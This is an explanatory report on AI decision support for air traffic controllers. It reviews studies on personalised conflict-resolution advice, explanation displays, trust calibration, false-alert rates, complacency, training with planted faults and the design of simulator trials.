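All three differences were statistically significant, and no controller reported in the debriefings that they had recognised their own work. The percentages come from 512 advisories, 32 per controller. That is twice the sixteen runs in the written procedure, probably because each controller worked through the set once under each rule for unanswered advisories.

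Heavier traffic raised acceptance about as much as a familiar solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in the busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in the quiet ones. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully.

The simulation was also far from normal work. It ran at four times real speed, without wind, and every aircraft stayed at one level. Controllers could change only headings and speeds, so they could not use the simplest solution to many conflicts, such as stopping a climb a thousand feet below crossing traffic. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of sixteen papers, cites two studies in which controllers preferred changing an aircraft's level to changing its heading. The "own solution" that MUFASA replayed was therefore the controller's choice among heading and speed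 changes only.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that were based on their own solutions. They might have been inconsistent, biased against machines or unwilling to take advice from anyone, or the display might not have shown why the advice made sense. A follow-up study examined these possibilities with fourteen Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees. Westin, Borst and Hilburn also report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some of MUFASA's "own" solutions were averages of a controller's four attempts, so some controllers may have rejected a solution they had never used in exactly that form.

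To test consistency, the researchers had all fourteen controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Seven usually sent the aircraft they chose to control behind the other one, four usually sent it in front, and three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Most had a stable strategy but varied the details, so an advisory could match a controller's strategy and still propose a turn the controller would not have made that day.

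Asking controllers about their style would not have shown how they solved this conflict. Seven of them consistently had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, none chose that result and four chose the opposite.

To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from an air traffic controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. On a sliding scale, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were equivalent. Two controllers admitted accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one explained that there had been "no reason to distrust them".

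The nine trainees compared two versions of the display. The simpler one showed conflicts only at the aircraft's current speed, while the fuller one showed them at all speeds, as triangles. Trainees found the reasons for a solution much easier to understand with the triangles, but they accepted advice equally often with both versions. They accepted 77.8 percent of the advisories that matched their own style and 66.7 percent of the others. With eighteen advisories of each kind, the difference was only two advisories and was not significant.

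Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation for the 64 rejections, but the tests of bias and display were too small to rule either out.

Some of these papers report the same data, so they are not independent evidence. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports on the same nine trainees, and Westin, Borst and Hilburn had already published the Shannon result in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013). The 2025 survey cites two papers on the Shannon experiment side by side, which makes the support for personalised advice look broader than it is.

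### MAHALO: personal, average or optimised advice

MAHALO set out to replace the recordings with machine learning. Working controllers in Italy and Sweden first solved 36 conflicts each by hand, six conflicts repeated six times. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and issued advisories of three kinds:

- Personal advice followed the individual controller's earlier solutions.
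- Group advice came from a neural network trained on everyone's solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' habits. A learning program adjusted a conventional algorithm to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

Each kind appeared with three levels of explanation: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with the Solution Space Diagram, or the line and the diagram plus text stating the separation distance the advice aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

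Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a network for each controller, so the researchers built the personal models themselves from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that 34 controllers took part and that the analysis covered 32 of them. Other project documents give 35 or 36 participants. The training set contained 1,296 solutions, which at 36 per controller is consistent with 36 participants.

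| Country and scenario | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Which advice controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

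Personal advice did not do better in every scenario. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the advice modelled on them. They changed the separation distance in the optimised advice by an average of 0.5 nautical miles, compared with 1.6 in the personal advice. In the first Swedish scenario, controllers changed the optimised advice more, by an average of 2.0 nautical miles, compared with 0.7 for the personal advice.

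"Optimised" meant different things in the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. In Italy it proposed small turns early, with a modest margin between aircraft. In Sweden it gave its advice much later, with a margin more than twice the legal minimum. The comparison therefore can't show whether controllers prefer familiar advice to efficient advice in general. The explanations had no significant overall effect, and ratings tended to fall slightly as controllers saw more information.

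Westin and colleagues then split the controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. Those with a closer match generally responded better to the advice. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, they typically left the distance unchanged, while the others changed it by 2.6 miles.

The pattern is plausible but not firmly established. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four scenarios allow 84 comparisons between groups of only seven or nine people. Eleven were statistically significant, compared with the four or so expected by chance, and one of those contradicted the pattern.

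CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, accurately says that personalisation had an effect "but not in a uniform direction". Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that highly personalised advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefit, but the mixed ratings only weakly support this. Their more modest suggestion, to let the assistant adapt to each controller's preferred separation distance, fits the results better. It also needs far less data, because the assistant has to learn one number per controller instead of a model of how they think.

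### Is acceptance the right goal?

None of these experiments deliberately included unsafe advice. At Shannon, the researchers even told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict. Accepting every advisory was therefore safe, and the experienced Swedish controllers came close to doing so. In live traffic, an advisory may fail to account for an aircraft or a storm, and safety then depends on the controller rejecting it.

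Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 advisories, of which 20 are faulty, and two controllers handle them as follows. The rates are invented.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Faulty advice accepted | 80% | 20% |
| All advice accepted | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Faulty advisories carried out | 16 | 4 |
| Sound advisories rejected | 49 | 147 |

A team that reports only overall acceptance would prefer controller A, who lets through four times as many faults. Controller B is more cautious and so solves about a hundred more conflicts by hand. Which is better depends on what a fault could lead to, and the team can weigh that only if it measures the two acceptance rates separately. People sometimes accept bad advice wholesale. The Swedish follow-up cites an experiment in which one group of students followed a diagnostic aid in most trials, although it was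 wrong in a fifth of them.

Acceptance also doesn't show how much work it took to evaluate the advice. CORDIS notes that controllers with an advisory system have to make their own plan, then process the advice and compare the two. The MAHALO team recommends showing advice before the controller has decided what to do, which avoids some of that work. But advice that arrives first can influence the controller's decision. MAHALO's advisories always turned a single aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. A controller who sees a one-aircraft solution may never consider turning both.

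### Personalised advice as a second opinion

A second opinion is useful partly because it can differ from the first. Personalising an assistant removes disagreements that annoy controllers, but also some that would have warned them of a mistake. Suppose a controller and an assistant each overlook something important in one conflict out of twenty. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in one conflict out of 400. If the assistant has learned to imitate the controller, the figure could be as high as one in twenty.

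Defenders of personalisation can reply that the assistant can copy a controller's preferences about which aircraft to turn, in which direction and by how much, while separate software checks that the resulting paths are free of conflicts. This answers much of the objection, provided that the checking software never learns from the controller. It doesn't help with habits that the software can't assess, such as turning aircraft towards a neighbouring sector that is already busy.

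A compromise is to mix the two kinds of advice. The 2025 survey describes work by Guleria, Pham and Alam in which the software scores each possible solution for its similarity to the controller's habits (C) and for its efficiency (E). It then picks the solution with the highest total:

score = b × C + (1 − b) × E

The weight b sets the balance between familiarity and efficiency. Controllers liked the most familiar advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely efficient advice less. If that result holds up, an assistant could gain most of the efficiency while losing little acceptance.

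The balance could also shift over time. In their Swedish study, Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller, then moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This addresses the problem that controllers may not use a system until they trust it, but can't learn to trust it until they use it. However, controllers who trust a system because it imitates them have little evidence that its later, different advice is good. Westin warns in his thesis that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. At the very least, controllers should know that the advice is changing and be able to see how the newer kind has performed.

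The practical objections may matter more to a service provider. A controller taking over a sector has to understand the solutions already under way, which is easier if all controllers work in similar ways. A system that behaves differently for each user is harder to certify, especially if it keeps learning. Such a system also needs a lot of data. One project mentioned in the survey recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model two controllers, and the models predicted only heading changes.

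In that project, the more consistent controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The less experienced one sometimes adopted the other's solutions, judging them more efficient. If this holds beyond two people, personalisation makes the most difference to controllers who are least open to a second opinion.

The survey concludes that personalised advice tends to raise acceptance and is a promising line of research. It also lists over-trust as an unsolved problem that developers have given little thought in air traffic control. On the evidence so far, a team has good reason to adapt separation margins to the controller, within safe limits, but little reason to build a full imitation of the controller. Cocchioni and colleagues take a similar position in their guidelines, which advise against systems that only mimic the controller and recommend that the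 software explain its advice when it departs from the controller's preference.

### Explaining an advisory in a few seconds

The Shannon controllers took about five seconds to answer an advisory. People ordinarily read around four words a second, so a twenty-word explanation would leave no time to look at the traffic. The radar display therefore has to show most of an explanation graphically.

In the earlier example, the airliner is at level 340 and the second aircraft is climbing to 360. The airliner has just received a shortcut that takes it across the second aircraft's path. The second aircraft is passing level 310 at 2,000 feet a minute, and the assistant advises stopping its climb at level 330. The controller might have five questions.

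| Question | Answer | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Which flight? | The climbing one | Highlight its label |
| What changed? | The airliner's new route crosses the climb | Draw both paths to the point where they cross |
| Why now? | The aircraft reaches 330 in one minute, and the radio call takes about 20 seconds | Count down from 40 seconds |
| What happens next? | It levels off at 330 and continues to 360 once the airliner has passed | "Stop 330, then 360" |
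| What can I do? | Accept, choose another level or reject | Three buttons beside the label |

The controller has to read only four words and figures, apart from the countdown and the buttons. Further detail, such as the alternatives the software considered, can stay hidden until the controller clicks for it. The last row matters as much as the reasons. In MAHALO, controllers could adjust a heading by a few degrees before accepting it, and they appreciated that choice. The Swedish version, unlike the Italian one, also let them reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

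Two other European projects tried more elaborate explanations. One, ARTIMATION, showed eleven controllers and ten students a solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or a narrated account of how the data led to the proposal. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, report that the controllers were less optimistic than the students about the benefits, and that the explanations seemed more useful for planning than for urgent work. They argue that when time is short, showing the separation the advice will achieve is enough.

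TAPAS tested its tools with Spanish operational staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a conflict tool that listed the aircraft involved, the time and severity of the conflict, and possible instructions ranked by their chance of solving it. Users could hide any column. The tool first ran on a second screen, and controllers found it very useful when the team moved it onto the radar screen, because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. In a separate trial, staff who plan traffic flows a day ahead found a step-by-step account of the software's reasoning too detailed for daily work, but thought it would probably help in training and certification.

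It is still unclear whether explanations lead to better decisions. The Swedish trainees preferred the fuller display and felt they understood the advice better, but their acceptance of it did not change. In MAHALO, more information helped controllers notice that the advice aimed for a different distance than they did, and some then altered the advice. Westin and colleagues regard that as a proper use of an explanation, since controllers can only judge advice they understand. CORDIS makes the same argument with a thought experiment: if the software is bad, a good explanation ought to lower acceptance.

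A trial could test whether explanations help controllers decide by mixing sound and faulty advisories and showing half of each kind with an explanation. If the explanation helps, controllers will accept less of the faulty advice and about as much of the sound advice as they do without it. If they accept more of both, it has only made the software more persuasive. Whether an explanation helps depends partly on its content. Suppose the advice to stop at 330 overlooks a third aircraft already at that level. A text that mentions only the airliner would sound convincing, but a display that marks every aircraft the software considered would give the controller a chance to notice that the third is unmarked.

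Some users may not want reasons once they have seen that a system works. The Spanish flow planners already work with a Eurocontrol algorithm called CASA, which allocates delays to flights without explaining how. Valle and colleagues report that the planners trust it because it solves the problem.

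## Measuring trust and keeping it in line with reliability

The Spanish flow planners' trust in CASA is not evidence that it works well, though they may be right to trust it. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, and reliability is how often the automation gets the answer right under given conditions.

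Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) reports that in a Eurocontrol simulation, some controllers ignored a medium-term conflict probe because they doubted its reliability, and others because they found it unhelpful. A log of who opened the tool would not have distinguished the two groups, although only the first distrusted the tool.

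Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the capability changes, and specificity, which is whether that trust varies by function and situation or applies to the system as a whole.

Suppose an assistant's advice is right 99 percent of the time for level flights, 85 percent for climbs and descents, and 60 percent when storms force detours. If these cases make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of its advice, the advice is right 92 percent of the time overall. A controller who expects 92 percent everywhere is well calibrated on average, but overtrusts the assistant by 32 percentage points near storms.

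### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. In a common one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate how far they agree with twelve statements, for example that the system is reliable or that they are wary of it. Eurocontrol commissioned its own scale for simulations, the SHAPE ATM Trust Index (SATI).

When Goillau and colleagues tried SATI in two simulations, controllers objected to the word "trust". In their view, a controller either trusted a tool or did not, so a trust level of 57 percent was meaningless. Their confidence in the tool, however, varied with the situation. In a supplementary questionnaire, 78 percent agreed that they either trust automation or do not, and the same percentage said they had various degrees of confidence in it. Based on these percentages, the sample may have been as small as nine people.

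Just over half of the controllers said they would not use automation below a minimum level of trust, and they put the reliability needed for that trust at between 99.95 and 100 percent. Some said that automation should never fail, while others would accept one failure a year or one in 100,000 interactions. Goillau and colleagues report that the psychologist Neville Moray recommended also asking controllers how many failures they had recently experienced.

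These controllers cared more about how a tool failed than how often it failed. They would forgive it for missing a complicated conflict, but a single missed head-on conflict would end their trust. Judging a tool this way makes sense for conventional software, where an error on an easy case suggests a basic fault, but it is less dependable for machine learning, which can fail on cases people find easy and still do well on hard ones.

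Controllers also tended to rate a whole system as low as its least trusted part, so each tool needs its own questionnaire. Goillau and colleagues could not compare the trust scores with performance because one simulation had too few controllers and the other had technical problems.

Even a sound questionnaire cannot show calibration by itself. Controllers may give a score of 6 out of 7 to a tool that is right 99.9 percent of the time or to one that is right 80 percent of the time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises research that still relies on overall self-reported trust, because calibration is a relation between trust and capability. A team can get closer by asking controllers how many of the next 100 advisories near storms will be right, then comparing their answers with the log.

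### Acceptance, checking and eye movements

Reliance is easier than trust to compare with reliability because both reliance and reliability can be measured from records. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The same two rates distinguished the cautious controller from the compliant one in the earlier example of 1,000 advisories. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test of calibration as changing how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much people rely on it.

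Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice. Pushparaj, Ayeni and colleagues, in *A Quantum-Inspired Model for Human-Automation Trust in Air Traffic Control*, objected that questionnaires are subjective and scanned participants' brains while the participants judged five conflict advisories. They had usable data from two former controllers and two students. Because all the advice was correct, the scans cannot distinguish justified trust from overtrust.

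Researchers measure whether people check advice before acting on it, because acceptance alone doesn't show whether a controller looked at the traffic first. In a 2008 experiment in Berlin with a simulated process plant, participants could open the information needed to verify a diagnosis before acting on it, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recorded how much of it the participants opened. An air traffic simulator could log whether the controller displayed both flight paths before accepting a suggested turn.

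A controller can check only some of an assistant's advice without being complacent. Moray argued that the right amount of checking depends on how often the automation fails and how serious a failure would be. A team therefore has to decide which checks it expects for each kind of advice before it calls anyone complacent.

Controllers check much of their information by looking, without clicking on anything. An eye tracker records where they look, for how long and in what order. For a proposed climb, the team could count how often the controller looked at the traffic above before accepting. Eye tracking could also test what the controllers in Maastricht said about paying less attention to automated flights. But people can look at a label without taking in the level on it, so the team also needs a second measure, such as asking about that aircraft or planting an error.

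### Trust and reliance in a NASA simulation

*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) measured trust and reliance in the same people. At NASA's Ames Research Center, retired controllers handled simulated arrivals for Atlanta and tried to deliver each flight close to its scheduled time. A tool predicted how early or late a flight would be and suggested a speed on request. The six test conditions ranged from no added error to large errors in both the wind forecast and the predicted descent.

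Hunt measured reliance by the difference between the speed the tool advised and the speed the controller issued. Hunt tested whether this difference was related to the delay on the display. After each 55-minute run, the controllers also rated eight statements about trust.

The relation was significant in two of the six conditions, which combined realistic descent errors with moderate or large wind errors. Trust stayed high throughout. On a seven-point scale, the controllers agreed with positive statements 3.9 points more, on average, than with negative ones. Their positive ratings differed noticeably from those in other conditions in only one of the two conditions where the relation was significant. Hunt concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

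The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from three controllers. A fourth stopped using the speed tool after the second run and later explained that it was "jumping all over the place", even with no added errors. Hunt removed this controller from all the analyses, so there is no trust score to compare with the clearest loss of reliance. The published statistics also suggest that Hunt counted each controller's answer to each statement as a separate case, which makes the sample look larger than three people. A relation that is significant in one condition but not in another does not prove that behaviour changed between them.

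### Why most alerts from an accurate tool can be false

Real conflicts are rare, so even an accurate tool may give more false alerts than true ones. In this hypothetical example, a probe examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 95 percent of the conflicts and gives a false alert for 2 percent of the other pairs.

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

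share of alerts that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

The probe classifies about 98 percent of aircraft pairs correctly, but only about one in three of its alerts is real. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since only about one in 1,900 of the pairs the probe does not flag is in conflict. A controller whose trust is well calibrated would check an alert before acting on it.

Controllers learn about the probe's false alerts much sooner than its missed conflicts. They see about 40 false alerts for every missed conflict, and may work for months without seeing the probe miss one. They also get poor feedback on true alerts, because a controller who turns an aircraft after an alert never finds out whether the two flights would have come too close.

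Before controllers have used a tool, their trust depends on its reputation and on gossip, according to Lee and See. Later it can rest on how well the tool performs, and on understanding how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Trust tends to be more stable when it has several of these foundations than when it has one. For example, a controller who knows that a conflict alert does not use flight plans will understand why it goes off for two aircraft heading for the same point when one is about to turn away, and can discount that alert without discounting the next one.

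### Setting the threshold

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the FAA, uses signal detection theory to explain the trade-off in setting an alert threshold, the amount of evidence of a conflict the software needs before it gives an alert. A lower threshold catches more conflicts but produces more false alerts. Catching more conflicts with fewer false alerts requires better data or better predictions.

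The table applies this to the same 1,000 pairs. It assumes that the evidence for real conflicts and for harmless pairs follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 84 | 11% |
| Medium | 9.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 32% |
| High | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 79% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about 12 false alerts for each extra conflict caught, and lowering it from medium to low adds about 160. The medium threshold is therefore the best of the three if missing a conflict is worse than 12 false alerts but not as bad as 160.

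Designers of a medium-term probe can set a fairly high threshold for alerting, because the controller and the short-term alert may still catch what the probe misses. If the short-term alert misses a conflict, little except TCAS and the pilots' own eyes can catch it, so the alert's designers have reason to accept many more false alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for look-ahead time, since earlier warnings also bring more false alerts.

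### Controllers working with imperfect aids

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a conflict detection aid in two experiments. Both simulated free flight, the proposal that Dekker and Woods had studied on paper. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

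The second result shows that when an aid fails, people using it can do worse at that moment than people with no aid. The result concerns one conflict, so it doesn't show that an imperfect aid does more harm than good over a whole shift. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested 24 participants with software that proposes solutions to conflicts. They conclude that an imperfect aid helps in both light and heavy traffic if its reliability is above a certain threshold.

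One often-cited estimate, from a 2013 analysis by Rein and colleagues that combined earlier experiments, associates better performance with a reliability of 67 percent. Whether a tool meets that figure depends on how reliability is defined. In the base-rate example, the probe classifies 98 percent of all pairs correctly, but only 32 percent of its alerts are real, so it exceeds 67 percent on the first measure and falls short on the second.

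Complacency is a likely explanation for what happened with the failing aid. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, appears when other tasks compete for attention, and is not cured by simple practice. Providers can't prevent it by screening staff with a questionnaire, either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

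### Real alerts in control centres

Frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore an alarm, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested for this effect among air traffic controllers, whose conflict alerts have been giving false alarms for years. They examined radar data surrounding 495 alerts at American en-route centres and classed 45 percent of the alerts as false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent. If controllers had learned to ignore alerts, those at the centres with the most false alarms should have missed more of the true ones or reacted to them later.

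The researchers found neither effect. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these included true alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert began. A second paper by the team, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports much the same for 497 alerts at five centres.

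Allendoerfer and colleagues were less reassured by similar data on 607 conflict alerts from en-route and terminal facilities. Controllers made no response to 62 percent of the en-route alerts, and none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert in 67 percent of cases. They estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were a nuisance. That estimate is far above 45 percent because it includes valid alerts about conflicts that the controller was already solving.

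Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, but Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because such alerts interrupt controllers and may dull their response to real danger. The two studies are probably not independent, since Wickens commented on the FAA analysis and both studies covered five en-route centres.

The field data give good reason to doubt that false alerts alone make experienced controllers ignore true ones. They are weaker evidence about controllers who have overlooked a conflict and depend on the alert to notice it, because controllers who act early are seldom in that situation. An assistant that takes over conflict detection could make that situation much more common.

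Evidence from false-alert rates of 28 to 58 percent also doesn't show what happens at much higher rates. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over eleven months. Only two were valid, a false-alert rate of 99.4 percent. In 229 cases, the software had compared an aircraft with a duplicate of its own track. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed such alerts before acknowledging them and 7 said they simply suppressed them. No incident followed, but there was hardly any opportunity for one with only two valid alerts in eleven months.

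### Recent experiments with AI advice

Newer experiments measure under-reliance and over-reliance separately, though mostly outside air traffic control. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. Skill at the task did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams relied on it too little, and some weak ones too much.

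The errors increased sharply when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. This is another argument against an assistant that imitates its controller.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. It counts trust as miscalibrated when someone misses the error and still reports high trust or agreement. When the final verdict was correct, this happened in 42 percent of cases where the reasoning left something out, 11 percent where it contradicted itself and 9 percent where it contained something invented. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 35, 14 and 12 percent. The third aircraft overlooked in the earlier example explanation would be an omission of this kind.

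In a study by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, controllers watched two types of AI agent control simulated traffic. They found it somewhat helpful to see how the agents made decisions, but they trusted an agent only if they could make sense of it in an operational context and judged its actions to be professionally competent. These preliminary findings come from controllers watching the agents, so they concern trust more than reliance.

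### Showing uncertainty

Some controllers in Eurocontrol's simulation asked for a display of the system's confidence in its answers. Such a display can mislead unless the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90 in 100 advisories marked 90 percent turn out to be right. The developer should check this separately for storms, climbs and other difficult conditions.

Even accurate confidence figures may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which showing the model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. People also needed knowledge that the model lacked. A controller can correct the software if she knows, and it doesn't, that a pilot has just asked to avoid a storm. If she sees only the data the software has, she has little basis for disagreeing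 with it.

The same paper mentions a study in which people made more accurate decisions when researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was. That can happen when people use good advice too little, but exaggerated confidence would also make them accept more bad advice. A service provider that exaggerated an assistant's confidence would be giving up calibration to raise acceptance.

Words or colours may work better than percentages in alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more noticeable as the situation grows more urgent. Likelihood alerts are similar, but their levels show how probable the danger is. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, call for more research into the possible benefits of these alerts.

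### Training with deliberate failures

Controllers already calibrate their trust in the tools they use. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers in two British operations rooms learn which unusual cases to check, compare one tool with another when in doubt, and use their understanding of how each tool works. These controllers are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. In their earlier study, Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool need not be perfect if controllers know where it becomes unreliable and how to work around it.

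Training can speed up this learning. Hunt describes a 2003 conflict-detection experiment in which Masalonis and Parasuraman compared participants who had been taught to expect errors, and where the errors might come from, with participants who had not. The trained participants reported high trust when the tool was reliable and low trust when it was not.

In the Berlin experiment, researchers exposed some of the 24 participants to automation failures during training. These participants later checked the automation's advice more thoroughly than those who had seen it work perfectly, but the researchers warned that such training might not be enough to prevent complacency. Because this was a laboratory study with a process plant, a service provider would have to test how long the benefit lasts among controllers.

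Failures in training should resemble the ones the assistant is likely to produce. If training shows only a blank screen or an absurd heading, controllers learn that failures are obvious. They learn more from a credible proposal that overlooks one aircraft. The instructor should mix these cases with plenty of sound advice, or controllers may learn to reject all of the assistant's advice.

### Gradual exposure

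Several projects recommend introducing an assistant a few functions at a time. Controllers come to trust automation as they use it, as they did within one session in Maastricht, but their trust does not necessarily become better calibrated. If they first use an assistant in quiet traffic, they learn how reliable it is there and may expect the same in a storm. Controllers therefore need time to learn how reliable the assistant is for each new function or traffic condition, starting in the simulator with examples of where it fails.

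Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers use shortcuts and unspoken agreements with people whose style they know, but work more formally and state their intentions explicitly with someone who has recently qualified. They start with some trust in the newcomer because of the qualification, then adjust it as they work together. An assistant can be introduced in the same way, with explicit confirmation of its actions at first and fewer confirmations as evidence of its reliability builds up. Some of the confirmations should return after a software update, because the assistant may behave differently.

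### When failures become rare

When failures are rare, a controller's own experience is no longer useful for calibrating trust. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is faulty and a controller receives 600 in three months. There is a 55 percent chance that none of the 600 is faulty. Even a controller who checked every one and found no fault could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 200. The provider therefore has to combine the records of many controllers and tell the controllers what it finds, including the conditions in which the failures occurred.

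Rare failures are also harder to catch, because people check less when they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 advisories, of which 200 are faulty, and controllers catch 80 percent of the faults and miss 40. An improved version gives only 20 faulty advisories in 10,000, but controllers now check less and catch only 30 percent of them, so they miss 14. The sector is safer overall, although each fault is three and a half times as likely to be missed.

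A smaller improvement could make the whole system less safe. If the new version had 50 faults and controllers caught only 10 percent of them, 45 would get through. The developer therefore can't assume that better software makes the system safer without measuring how controllers respond to it.

Planting faults in simulator sessions gives controllers some continuing experience of the assistant failing. It can't fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure, because controllers know to expect planted faults in a simulator. Deliberately issuing an unsafe advisory in live traffic would be hard to defend, so the provider should plant faults only in training and, in live operations, monitor how controllers normally check the assistant's advisories.

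### Practice without the tool

Controllers can recognise bad advice only if they know what good control looks like. Procter and Rouncefield cite several researchers who warn that controllers who only supervise an AI agent may lose their skills. In Britain, controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for their sector. If a provider counted time spent watching an agent towards those hours, a controller could meet the requirement without practising the work.

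There is little direct evidence on how quickly controllers lose skills when they use AI, but evidence from other professions gives some cause for concern. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Controllers' work consists largely of such mental tasks.

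Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction, but in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

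Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, continuing hands-on control and training in the agent's methods and limits. Manual practice has to include the tasks the assistant normally does. An hour of manual work in a quiet sector maintains radio technique but not the ability to resolve several conflicts at once. If the provider has raised a sector's traffic limit because of the assistant, controllers can no longer safely practise by hand at that level in live traffic, so the provider has to schedule the sessions in a simulator.

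## Running a simulator trial with controllers

Developers use simulators to find out whether an assistant helps. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, controllers work simulated traffic in real time with the assistant, while researchers record what the controllers do and how they feel. CODA's final trial lasted one week and involved four controllers. What researchers can learn from a trial that small depends largely on choices they make beforehand.

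### Choosing the comparison

A trial needs a more specific question than "Does the assistant work?", such as "In heavy traffic, is controllers' average workload rating with the assistant at most 5 points higher than with today's tools?" This question specifies the measure, the traffic level, the baseline and the largest increase the team would accept.

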